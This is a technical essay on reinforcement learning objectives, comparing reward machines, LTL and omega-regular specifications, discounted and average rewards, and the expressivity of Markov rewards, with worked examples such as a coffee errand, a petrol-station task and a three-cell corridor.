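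*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The automaton has three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. A run succeeds if the automaton reaches the one-visit state and stays there. The corresponding formula is ¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p means that the car is at the station. This automaton looks like a reward machine without rewards. The difficulty is adding rewards that lead a learning agent to the behavior the automaton accepts.

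### "Always stay safe"

Subramani and colleagues use a tiny environment to prove that discounted rewards cannot always reproduce an LTL ordering. The agent starts in a state s₀. One action keeps it there, and another takes it to a state it can never leave. If that second state is unsafe and a policy enters it by mistake with probability e on each step, the chance of staying safe for n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 steps, about 0.005% after 10,000, and zero over an infinite run. The formula G *safe* therefore gives the policy a value of 1 if e = 0 and 0 for any e above 0.

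A discounted reward of 1 per safe step gives an expected return of (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − e)), which has no such jump. The returns below use γ = 0.99.

| Error rate e | Probability of staying safe forever | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 99.0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 90.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 49.7 |

Adding machine states cannot produce the jump either. A policy that sometimes errs behaves like the perfect policy until its first error, so their returns can differ only from then on. If a machine's rewards lie between 0 and 1, a first error on step t + 1 can change the return by at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Averaged over the time of the first error, the change is at most e/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − e))). For e = 0.001 this bound is 9.1, which the simple reward in the table already reaches. Larger rewards raise the bound, but it still goes to zero as e does. The LTL ordering requires all policies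 with e above 0 to tie and the perfect policy to rank above them. But if those policies tie, their common value must equal the limit as e goes to 0, which is the perfect policy's value, so the perfect policy ties with them.

This proves a gap in expressive power, but it is a weak reason to prefer LTL. The discounted reward also ranks the perfect policy first. The two objectives differ only in how they rank imperfect policies, and LTL gives one error in a million steps the same score as an error on every other step. If errors are unavoidable, every policy scores 0 and the formula gives the agent no guidance.

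LTL is also too coarse to rank some sets of policies. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't. The policy's value is therefore 1 or 0, so, as Subramani and colleagues point out, no formula can put three such policies in strict order. A Markov reward can, for example by giving 1, 0 and −1 for three different actions. A designer who wants coffee soon, rather than merely at some point, could write a formula with a deadline, but all runs that meet the deadline would still have the same value, as would all runs that miss it.

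Discounting does more harm when it changes which policy is best. Suppose an agent can take two routes to a goal. The long one takes 100 steps and always succeeds, while the short one takes 10 steps and succeeds half the time. Under the formula F *goal*, the long route is better, with probability 1 against ½. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the long route has an expected return of 0.99⁹⁹, about 0.37, and the short route ½ × 0.99⁹, about 0.46. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects the ranking, but a long enough safe route would again score lower than the short one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that no translation from reaching a goal to discounted rewards preserves even near-optimality in every environment.

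### What an agent can learn from finitely many steps

Yang and colleagues ask whether an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can learn an LTL objective with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, as it can for discounted rewards. Under this guarantee, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the agent finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps it needs may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities.

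They prove that an LTL formula has this guarantee if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps H after which every run has definitely satisfied or violated it. For example, "safe for the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "always safe" and "eventually reach the goal" are not, because the first violation or success can come arbitrarily late.

The proof uses two environments in which the agent waits in a state g with two actions. In the first, a₁ leads to the goal with probability p and a₂ leads to a trap with probability p; otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second, the actions are swapped. Always taking the right action reaches the goal with certainty in either environment, however small p is. But until the agent first leaves g, its experience is the same in both, so it can't tell which one it is in. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments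 add up to 1, so no policy is close to optimal in both. Yang and colleagues show that the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of samples is enough for every environment, even if the agent can sample any state and action it chooses.

They also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell, which is consistent with the theorem.

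Discounting avoids the problem because rewards in the distant future add little to the return. If reaching the goal in the same environments earns a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99 and p equal to one in a million, the best policy has an expected return of only about 0.0001. Both actions are therefore well within a tolerance of 0.1, and an agent that has learned nothing already meets the guarantee. The continuity that prevents a discounted reward machine from reproducing "always safe" is thus closely related to what makes it learnable. The usual guarantees for discounted rewards apply to the machine through its product process.

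Yang and colleagues list several ways around the result. A designer can add a deadline, which makes the formula finitary, or assume something about the environment, such as a known lower bound on its nonzero transition probabilities. An algorithm can also report the best tolerance it has achieved within a time budget, but that tolerance may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### Rewards that don't match the automaton

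An alternative to learning LTL objectives directly is to try to turn the automaton into a reward and use standard algorithms. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed doing this with a Rabin automaton and no further memory, but a policy could maximize the resulting reward without maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proves that no translation of this kind avoids this problem for Rabin automata in general, whether the agent discounts or averages its rewards.

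In one of their examples, the agent chooses a or b on every step and must eventually settle on one of them, no matter which. If the acceptance condition can refer to transitions, a Rabin automaton with a single state is enough, since it only has to check that one action occurs infinitely often and the other finitely often. With one automaton state, the reward can depend only on the latest action. If it is x for a and y for b, always choosing a gives an average reward of x, and always choosing b gives y. Tossing a fair coin on every step satisfies the objective with probability 0, but its average reward is (x + y)/2, which can't be lower than both x and y. Discounting gives the same result. The XOR task fails by the same arithmetic, but here the reward comes from an automaton that accepts exactly the right runs.

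Adding memory solves this problem, because an automaton large enough to recognize the right behavior is not always large enough to reward it. An automaton with two states can store the last action, and the reward can be 1 for repeating it and 0 for switching. Always choosing a or always choosing b then gives an average reward of 1, while choosing by coin toss gives ½. Hahn and colleagues list faithful translations for parity automata, which give each state a priority and check the highest priority that recurs forever. However, converting a Rabin automaton to a parity automaton can increase the number of states by a factorial factor.

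Faithful translations also exist for suitable Büchi automata, but they usually have a parameter, such as a discount factor, whose safe values depend on the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines a reward for entering accepting states of the product process. It proves, under an assumption common in the field, that maximizing the discounted return also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Guarantees for continuous states and actions remain an open problem. Le and colleagues object to discounted translations in general because choosing a suitable discount factor requires knowing the exact transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have.

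### Averaging over an infinite run

Le and colleagues drop discounting and use the limit-average reward, the reward per step in the long run:

J(π) = lim inf (1/t) E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ] as t → ∞.

The long-run average ignores any finite number of rewards, so a single early mistake matters only if it changes the rewards forever after. A Markov reward is still not enough under this criterion, as the petrol example proves. The car can stay in a state s₀ or drive to the station and back. Under any Markov reward, a car that visits the station once and then stays in s₀ has the same long-run average as one that never leaves s₀, since both end up repeating the same transition. However, only the car that visits the station satisfies the objective.

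A reward machine can express the objective of exactly one visit by counting visits. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one and 0 otherwise, so the limit-average reward is 1 if there is exactly one visit and 0 if there is any other number. The main theorem of Le and colleagues is that every omega-regular objective has a finite reward machine for which any policy that maximizes limit-average reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the objective. The machine doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

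Rewarding the agent whenever it is in a part of the product process where it could go on satisfying the objective forever is not enough, because the agent may stay there without doing so. Suppose the objective is to visit s₁ infinitely often, and the agent can either stay in s₀ or move back and forth between s₀ and s₁. Both states belong to such a part, so an agent that stays in s₀ forever would get the full reward. Le and colleagues instead choose one action for each state so that an agent following these actions keeps returning to an accepting state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent first departs from these actions, and 0 from then on.

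If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, this takes only one state more than the Rabin automaton. Otherwise the machine has to record every transition the agent has seen and revise its chosen actions when a new one appears, which makes its size exponential in the number of possible transitions. With two environment states, two actions and three automaton states, there are up to 24 transitions to record, which gives 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible records. The machine also has to read the full transitions, because Alur and colleagues had already proved that no general translation exists if it reads only their labels. The construction is useful in a proof, but it is far larger than the small task diagrams that reward machines are usually meant to provide.

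The theorem also does not fully preserve the orderings that the previous section used to measure expressivity. A policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of success, and their optimal values are equal, so near-optimal policies for the reward are also near-optimal for the objective. But a successful policy can have a low average reward. In the example with s₀ and s₁, suppose an agent moves to s₁ and back, waits one step in s₀, and repeats this forever. It satisfies the objective, but its average reward is 0 because waiting was not the chosen action.

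### Learning in the limit

Le and colleagues use their translation to prove that an agent can eventually learn omega-regular objectives, though without a known bound on the number of steps. At stage k, the agent solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k and a tolerance of 1/k, allowing a failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so the agent almost surely fails at only finitely many stages. After some stage, all its policies are optimal, but the agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage.

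Palasamudram and colleagues prove a similar guarantee without rewards, for the task of reaching a goal. This task is central to the general problem, because an agent maximizes its chance of satisfying an omega-regular objective by maximizing its chance of reaching product states from which success is certain. At stage k, their algorithm guesses that no nonzero transition probability is below 1/2ᵏ and uses the same number as its tolerance and failure probability. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the guess is right from stage 10 onward. If the best policies beat all other deterministic memoryless ones by at least 0.01, the tolerance is small enough from stage 7. The chance that any stage from 10 onward fails is below 0.2%. Le and colleagues had already proved that exactly optimal policies emerge after finitely many stages, and the newer work relates the stage to properties of the environment.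 On standard benchmarks, optimal policies appeared quickly. An agent that doesn't know the smallest transition probability or the gap between policies cannot tell that stage 10 is enough, so the guarantee is consistent with the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues.

Most algorithms for average reward also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and the petrol machine breaks this assumption because its count never goes back down. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) covers only objectives that no finite beginning of a run can violate, such as visiting a room infinitely often. This excludes "always stay safe", which one unsafe step violates for good. For the objectives it covers, the paper builds reward machines whose product with the environment keeps every state reachable from every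 other, so the agent can learn in one uninterrupted run without resets. In the experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed. The designer can also add an ordinary average reward to rank the policies that have the highest probability of satisfying the formula, which makes up for some of LTL's coarseness.

### Memory and the criterion

The examples show that adding memory and replacing discounting with averaging are separate changes, which advocates of automata can easily confuse. "Always stay safe" needs no extra memory in the environment of Subramani and colleagues, because the state already shows whether the agent has entered the unsafe state. A Markov reward of 1 for being in s₀, averaged over time, gives the perfect policy a value of 1 and all others 0, exactly matching the LTL values. With discounting, no reward machine of any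 size can reproduce that ordering.

The petrol task, by contrast, needs memory but not a change of criterion. Every discounted Markov reward has an optimal memoryless policy, and a deterministic memoryless car visits the station either never or repeatedly. A discounted reward machine solves the problem in this small deterministic environment by giving a reward of 1 for the first visit and −1 for the second. Le and colleagues prove that average reward without memory fails. For omega-regular objectives in general, their translation needs both memory and the change of criterion. Their theorem is therefore evidence that a finite automaton can supply the missing memory, but not that adding an automaton to standard discounted learning gives the agent the full expressive power of LTL.

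A discounted reward machine can rank all policies by their probability of satisfying a finitary formula. As with trajectories of fixed length, it can give no reward before step H, then 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Every successful run is rewarded on the same step, so a policy's expected return is γᴴ⁻¹ times its probability of success. A designer who can put a deadline on the task therefore keeps the LTL ordering, the discounted criterion and the finite-sample guarantee, though the machine may have to count to H.

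## The argument from expressivity, premise by premise

The argument that expressive power justifies reward machines has four premises:

1. Some tasks that designers want depend on history.
2. No Markov reward on the environment's state expresses those tasks.
3. The objective must therefore carry memory.
4. An automaton is the right way to carry it.

The coffee errand seems to satisfy all four premises. But a designer can also add a "has coffee" bit to the state and use a Markov reward without an automaton, so at least one premise is too strong.

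### Do the tasks really depend on history?

Even simple goals can require a reward that depends on history. Bacchus and colleagues consider an agent that should achieve a goal once, in a process that then continues. If the designer rewards every step on which the goal holds, the agent earns more by keeping it true. To reward only the first success, the designer has to make the reward depend on whether the agent has succeeded before. Their example of delivering coffee only on request also requires a history-dependent reward.

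Some of this dependence on history comes from how the designer describes the state. A real robot that has fetched coffee is holding a cup, and a state that included its gripper's contents would show this. The errand depends on history only because the state in the example is the agent's square. A spoken request is a better example of dependence on history because it may leave no trace in the room, in which case something has to record that it happened.

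Combining several objectives can also make rewards depend on history. In *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, Pitis (2022) adds two conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: the agent should be indifferent between options that are equally good for every objective, and its preferences should stay consistent over time. Pitis concludes that such an agent must admit history-dependent rewards, and links the conflict between these conditions and Markov reward to human procrastination.

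Different discount factors show how this can happen. Suppose an agent adds up two objectives, one discounted at 0.9 and the other at 0.5. At the start, a reward ten steps away is weighted by 0.35 in the first objective and 0.001 in the second. If the agent weighs the objectives equally again after those ten steps, it will abandon its original plans. To keep to them, it must give the second objective a weight of (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, about 0.003, relative to the first, so its reward depends on how many steps have passed.

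### What the reward hypothesis requires

The idea that rewards are enough for any task has a name, the reward hypothesis. In Richard Sutton's wording of 2004, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out the conditions under which this is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions over finite histories. If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and better distributions have higher expected utility. A reward follows immediately. If transition t comes after history h, let

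r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history with t added at the end. If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In the coffee errand, u is 1 for a history with a clean delivery and 0 for any other, so the agent gets 1 on the delivery step and 0 on every other step. In general, however, computing this reward takes a complete memory of the history, which a bounded agent or observer may not have.

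A Markov reward needs one more axiom, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for every transition t and every two continuations A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t), between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that can differ from one transition to another. Putting the same transition in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them, but may not create a difference or reverse it. The coffee errand breaks this rule. Let t be the step that picks up the coffee, A a walk from there to the office, and B an equally long walk that goes nowhere. Without t, both walks are worth 0. After t, A completes the errand and is worth 1, while B is still worth 0. The axiom would require 1 = γ(t) × 0. The XOR task breaks it too, because the first action determines which second action is better.

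The paper proves that a Markov reward with such discounts represents the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. The varying discount is a limited kind of memory. If breaking a decoration has a discount of 0, nothing that happens afterwards counts, and the "broken" state in the reward machine has the same effect. When a designer supplies the rewards to a separate agent, the designer in the paper's setup multiplies each reward by the product of all the earlier discounts, and so must keep track of that product.

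These theorems expose a gap between the second and third premises. If a goal satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but violates temporal γ-indifference, a Markov reward fails to express it for lack of memory. If the goal violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, no utility over histories represents it, so adding memory does not help. The paper's example of such a goal is to maximize one expected reward while keeping another at or above zero, which violates the independence and continuity axioms.

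An objective that penalizes risk can have both problems. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1, and a policy's score is the mean of the total minus λ times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, and scores higher if λ is above 2. No policy that ignores the first reward can eliminate the variance. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and recommends a larger state. If the state records the first reward, a Markov reward can make the zero-variance policy optimal. But it can't reproduce the ranking of all policies, because variance is not the average of a score given to each episode.

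### Making the state larger

When a goal has a utility over histories, enlarging the state always removes the expressivity limit. In the XOR task, adding the previous action to the state is enough. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the same counterexample with what *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes as a simple procedure for constructing states.

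In the extreme case, the state is the whole history. Taking action a appends a and the next environment state s′ to the history, with the same probability p(s′ | s, a) as before, where s is the latest environment state. Any history-dependent reward is then a function of the current state, the action and the next state, so it is Markov. The second premise is therefore true only for a fixed choice of state. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask whether history-dependent rewards would also require a change of state space.

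A defender of reward machines can reply that nobody could learn over whole histories. With two actions, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sequences of 100 moves. The agent never returns to the same history within an episode, and if it stores a separate value for each history, it can't apply what it learns about leaving square 1 after one history to leaving square 1 after another.

The enlargement therefore has to be selective, and someone must decide what to record, which takes care even in small cases. Suppose an agent should earn a reward for delivering coffee within ten steps of a request. Only the most recent request matters, so eleven cases are enough, one for each possible delay and one for no request in time. A designer who instead recorded whether each of the last ten steps contained a request would have 1,024 combinations.

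This reply is a good argument for summarizing the history, but it doesn't show that a person has to write the summary. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, 2022) shows that when a suitable summary of the history restores the Markov property, an agent can learn that summary during training. The method combines an automata-learning algorithm with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and it has a PAC guarantee whenever both do.

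### Counting the histories that matter

Automata theory gives an exact measure of how much a summary must contain. When the reward depends on the sequence of labels so far, two histories are *equivalent* if every possible continuation earns the same rewards after both. A summary can merge equivalent histories but must distinguish all others.

If there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories, they are the states of a reward machine. Adding the same label to two equivalent histories keeps them equivalent, because that label followed by any continuation of the longer histories is a continuation of the shorter ones. The current class and the next label therefore determine both the next class and the reward. No machine can have fewer states than there are classes, because two histories that lead to the same state receive the same rewards on every continuation and so are equivalent. This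 is a version for rewards of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which is about automata that accept or reject sequences.

The coffee errand has three classes if we count steps after the end of an episode as earning 0. The continuation "office" earns 1 if the agent has coffee and 0 otherwise. The continuation "coffee, then office" earns 1 if the agent is still looking for coffee and 0 if the episode is over. No continuation distinguishes a delivered coffee from a broken decoration. The machine in the first section has four states because it keeps those two endings separate, but merging them would not change any reward.

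The saving is large even in the corridor. An eight-step trajectory there has 255 possible beginnings. If moving into an end wall leaves the agent where it is, the agent has not yet reached the coffee in 194 of them and has reached it in 61. A learner that used whole histories as its state would treat all 255 separately, although the reward distinguishes only these two kinds.

The task and the labels determine the number of classes, whatever form the memory takes. A program, a neural network or a person keeping notes must also tell the classes apart to give the right reward in every case.

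### A flag is already an automaton

Suppose a programmer writes the reward for the coffee errand by hand, with a variable *has_coffee* that starts as false. On each step, the code runs down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

- If the agent steps on a decoration, end the episode with reward 0.
- If it is at the office and *has_coffee* is true, end the episode with reward 1.
- If it is at the coffee, set *has_coffee* to true and give reward 0.
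- Otherwise, give reward 0.

This code gives the same reward as the machine for every sequence of labels. The two values of the variable correspond to the machine states u₀ and u₁, and the lines that change the variable or end the episode correspond to the transition function. Any finite memory with a deterministic update rule corresponds to an automaton in the same way. A program with n flags has at most 2ⁿ memory states, so an automaton with at most 2ⁿ states gives the same rewards. Conversely, a programmer can implement a reward machine with k states using one variable with k possible values. The labels that Bacchus and colleagues attach to states are also such a memory.

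The two descriptions can reward exactly the same things, but they can differ greatly in length. If an agent has to collect five items in any order, the code needs five flags, while an automaton drawn state by state needs 32 states to record what the agent has collected. For a task with a fixed sequence of stages, the automaton may be shorter and clearer.

A recurrent neural network on a digital computer is technically a finite automaton. With 64 memory units of 32 bits each, it has up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ states. The claim that an automaton is the right way to carry the memory excludes almost nothing if it covers networks like this. To be a recommendation, it has to mean a small automaton that somebody has written out or extracted, and the reasons for preferring one have to be something other than expressive power.

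### What a finite machine cannot count

According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can represent a history-dependent reward only if the reward distinguishes histories by finitely many regular expressions, the patterns that finite automata can recognize. They give the example that a reward machine cannot count how many times the agent has reached a state, though this applies only to counts with no upper bound. Three machine states were enough to distinguish no visits to a petrol station, one visit and more than one.

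For example, a robot can collect any number of parcels before it starts to deliver them. It earns a reward of 1 for locking the van if it has delivered exactly as many as it collected, and 0 otherwise. After three collections, the continuation "deliver three, then lock" earns 1. After four collections, the same continuation earns 0. Each number of collections therefore belongs to a different class, so there are infinitely many classes. A machine with 100 states must be in the same state after two different numbers of collections between 0 and 100, so it will give the wrong reward in one of those cases.

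If the van holds at most 20 parcels, the count has only 21 possible values, so a finite machine is enough. The same is true whenever episodes have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many label sequences. Even without such a limit, a finite machine can sometimes come close. In the example with two discount factors, the relative weight of the second objective is different on every step, so an exact machine would need infinitely many states. But after 20 steps the weight is below 0.00001, so a machine that counts to 20 and then ignores the second objective loses very little. In practice, a task more often calls for a finite machine that is too large for the designer to accept than for one with infinitely many states.

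This limit is separate from the difficulties with infinite runs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* ranks reward machines below LTL and omega-automata (automata that read infinite sequences) because reward machines cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. But omega-automata such as Büchi and Rabin automata also have finitely many states, so they could not count the parcels either. Their advantage comes from their rules for accepting or rejecting infinite runs.

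In return, finiteness keeps the product process finite whenever the environment is finite. Toro Icarte and colleagues can therefore reuse the standard proof that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent tries every action in every product state infinitely often. Each reward function that a reward machine can express also has a smallest such machine. An algorithm can check whether two machines always give the same rewards, or whether any sequence of labels earns a reward at all.

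### Machines with counters, stacks and noise

A machine with one counter can handle the parcels by adding one for each collection, subtracting one for each delivery and checking that the count is zero at the end. Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) add counters to a finite automaton in *Counting Reward Automata*, and the resulting machine can represent any reward that a formal language can describe. They prove that an agent with such a machine can solve more tasks than one with a finite machine, and that the extra power does not require a more complicated automaton.

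Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, object that counters can make the learning problem large. The diagram for the parcels stays the same however many there are, but the product process needs a separate copy of the environment for every value of the counter, so 1,000 parcels require 1,001 copies. With two or more counters, the machine also has the power of a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever give a reward.

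Varricchione and colleagues propose a smaller extension that gives the machine a single stack, a list where it can add, read or remove only the top item. In their example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the route it took. The machine adds each outward move to the stack. On the way back, it removes one move at a time and checks that the agent does the opposite. There can be 4¹⁰ (about a million) ten-move routes, each requiring a different return journey. Without a stack, an exact reward machine may therefore need about a million states for routes of that length alone, and infinitely many if routes can be any length.

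Although the reward depends on the whole route, the agent needs to see only the top of the stack to choose its next move. Varricchione and colleagues define policies that depend only on the top k items of the stack. For k = 1, the maze policy has to distinguish five cases: the four directions and an empty stack. The machine still stores the whole route and reveals it one move at a time. Computing a reward can thus require much more memory than the agent must see at any one step.

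A different kind of machine must still distinguish the same classes. Varricchione and colleagues consider sequences of zeros and ones followed by a marker and then the same sequence in reverse. After 20 symbols there are 2²⁰ beginnings, about a million, each with its own correct ending. Any machine that checks the endings therefore needs a different configuration for each beginning, whether it uses states, counters or a stack.

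Stochastic reward machines output distributions over rewards instead of fixed rewards, but they add no memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* proves that two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their rewards have the same expected values for every sequence of labels. Replacing each distribution with its mean therefore leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so the randomness adds no expressive power for ordinary reinforcement learning. The randomness does matter when an algorithm has to infer the machine from experience. If the same sequence of events gets a reward of 0.95 in one episode and 1 in another, no deterministic machine fits both. Existing methods then either fail or produce a very large machine that fits the noise. Inferring a stochastic machine avoids this, but the algorithm needs a known bound on the noise, and rewards with different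 means must not overlap so much that the noise hides the difference.

### Scores for whole trajectories, and rewards with several components

A designer can also give each trajectory a single score at the end instead of rewarding each step. The score can depend on anything that happened, including the number of parcels or the route through the maze. The designer may learn this score from human judgements. Subramani and colleagues point out that many existing methods instead learn a reward for each transition, which assumes that a suitable Markov reward exists. One example is the reward model used to train a simulated agent to do backflips. If the task depends on history, more judgements will not correct that assumption.

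Scores for trajectories are strictly more expressive than reward machines, but Subramani and colleagues expect them to be intractable to optimize in general. In one proof, they apply an arbitrary function to the discounted return of a trajectory and show that this is as expressive as scoring trajectories directly. Suppose moving right earns 1, moving left earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.1. The sequence right, left, right, right has a return of 1.011. The digits record every move, so a function of the return can depend on the entire history, however long, even though the rewards are Markov.

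Rewards with several components come closer to removing the need for memory. In one version, a policy is acceptable if its expected return in each component reaches a lower bound. Two components can express the XOR task this way, without a record of the earlier action. The first component's return equals the number of states in which the policy takes a₁, and the second component is the negative of the first. With bounds of 1 and −1, a deterministic policy is acceptable only if it takes a₁ in exactly one state, as the task requires.

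This works because XOR, as a task for deterministic policies, depends on a total. A policy that tosses a fair coin in each state also meets both bounds, even though it picks the same action in both states half the time. For the coffee errand, one component could count visits to the coffee and the other visits to the office, each with a bound of 1. If we ignore discounting, an agent that visits the office first and then gets the coffee would pass without delivering anything. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds that the extra expressive power of these rewards requires violating at least one of its axioms.

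An objective with more reward components can make more distinctions. One version that Subramani and colleagues compare applies an arbitrary function to the expected returns. To reach its full expressive power, it needs one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which would be 108,900 rewards for an office grid of 165 squares with four moves.

| Carrier | What it can record or distinguish | Main drawback |
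|---|---|---|
| Flags in reward code | Finitely many classes of histories | The learner normally sees only the reward |
| Reward machine | Finitely many classes of histories | The diagram can be much longer than the code |
| Stochastic reward machine | The same, with random rewards | No gain in expected return |
| Counting reward automaton | Counts without an upper limit | One copy of the environment per counter value |
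| Pushdown reward machine | A sequence that the agent must later reverse | The full stack has exponentially many possible contents |
| Score for whole trajectories | Anything that happened | Intractable to optimize in general |
| Several rewards with lower bounds | Averages of several quantities | Often cannot distinguish the order of events |

### Which premises survive

The first premise holds, because designers do want responses to requests, limits on repetition and tasks done in order, and the state often doesn't record the relevant events. The second premise is a theorem about a fixed state space, so it doesn't limit a designer who is free to change the state.

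The third premise is too strong in saying that the *objective* must carry the memory. If a goal has a utility over histories, whatever determines the reward must distinguish histories that are not equivalent, but the environment's state can do this, as can a variable in the reward code, a reward machine or the digits of a return. If a goal has no utility over histories, as with a constraint on an average, it may need a different kind of objective rather than more memory.

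The fourth premise fails as a claim about expressive power. If there are finitely many classes, every exact memory is equivalent to a finite automaton, so expressive power gives no reason to prefer a hand-designed one. If there are infinitely many, no finite automaton can distinguish them all.

The impossibility results therefore support the claim that the objective needs memory, in the weaker sense above, but not the further claim that a designer should write the memory out as an automaton and show it to the learner. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue for that further claim on the grounds that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. In the coffee errand, one agent might receive only the rewards, another might also see the current machine state, and a third might have the machine's full transition and reward functions.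 All three have the same objective, so any advantage of the second or third agent must come from how it learns or what its policy can see.

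## Memory in the reward and memory in the policy

An agent that learns the coffee errand may rely on memory in three places. The evaluator, which computes the reward, may record whether the agent has fetched coffee. The policy may have access to that fact when it chooses an action. The learning algorithm may also have access to the evaluator's rules and use them to compute what reward a step would have earned under other circumstances. A reward machine often supplies all three, which makes it easy to credit one with the benefits of another. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines the reward and the policy as separate functions of the sequence of states so far, so the two can depend on different parts of that sequence.

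### A corridor of three cells

A smaller corridor with three cells in a row (office, start and coffee) is enough to separate the roles. From the start cell, the agent can go left into the office, which ends the episode, or right to the coffee, which it picks up on arrival. From the coffee cell, it can only go back. The reward is 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent sees which cell it is in. Its only decision is which way to go from the start cell, and the right choice changes once it has coffee.

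Suppose first that the designer uses a Markov reward over the cells, such as 1 for entering the office. A memoryless agent goes left and gets 1. An agent that remembers everything does the same, because fetching coffee first would delay the reward by two steps and lower the return to 0.81. This agent can track whether it has coffee, but its reward doesn't depend on that.

Other Markov rewards don't solve the problem. Let y be the reward for entering the office and x the discounted reward for one round trip to the coffee and back. Going straight to the office returns y. Walking to the coffee and back forever returns x + 0.81x + 0.81²x + …, which is x/0.19. Fetching coffee once and delivering it returns

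x + 0.81y = 0.19 · (x/0.19) + 0.81 · y.

The successful policy's return is thus a weighted average of the returns of two failing policies, so it can't exceed both. The agent does best to fetch coffee forever if x is above 0.19y, and to skip the coffee if x is below that. If x is exactly 0.19y, all three policies tie.

### Why memory adds nothing to a Markov reward

A standard result is that every finite discounted process with a Markov reward has a deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal even among policies that remember the whole history and choose at random. In the corridor, a deterministic memoryless policy must either always go left or always go right from the start cell, and neither delivers coffee. Therefore, under every Markov reward, at least one policy that fails to deliver coffee is optimal.

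The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* prove the general result using the discounted visit counts from Abel and colleagues' test. These counts determine a policy's return under any Markov reward. For any policy and starting distribution, some memoryless policy has exactly the same counts. In each state, it takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the discounted visits to that state. Memory therefore can't raise the best achievable return. Randomness can't either, since the agent can always pick a single best action in each state.

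The policy that delivers coffee goes right from the start cell on its first step, which has discount weight 1, and left from the same cell on its third, which has weight 0.81. The matching memoryless policy goes right with probability 1/1.81, about 0.55, on every visit to that cell. Every Markov reward gives these two policies the same expected return, even though the first always delivers coffee and the second enters the office without it in 45% of episodes.

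### When the reward remembers

Now let the reward be the errand's own, which pays only for a delivery. Both deterministic memoryless policies earn 0, so a memoryless agent has to randomise. Let p be the probability that it goes right from the start cell, and let W be its expected return from that cell once it has coffee. With probability 1 − p it goes left and gets 1. Otherwise it makes a pointless round trip and is in the same position two steps later. Hence

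W = (1 − p) + 0.81pW, so W = (1 − p)/(1 − 0.81p).

At the beginning of the episode, going left earns nothing, and going right brings the agent back with coffee after two steps. Its expected return is therefore

V = 0.81pW = 0.81p(1 − p)/(1 − 0.81p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.81p² − 2p + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.70. The return is then about 0.39. This policy delivers coffee only in the 70% of episodes where it first moves right, and it makes an average of 2.3 unnecessary round trips before each delivery. A policy with one bit of memory moves right, back, then left, and gets its reward on the third step, for a return of 0.81.

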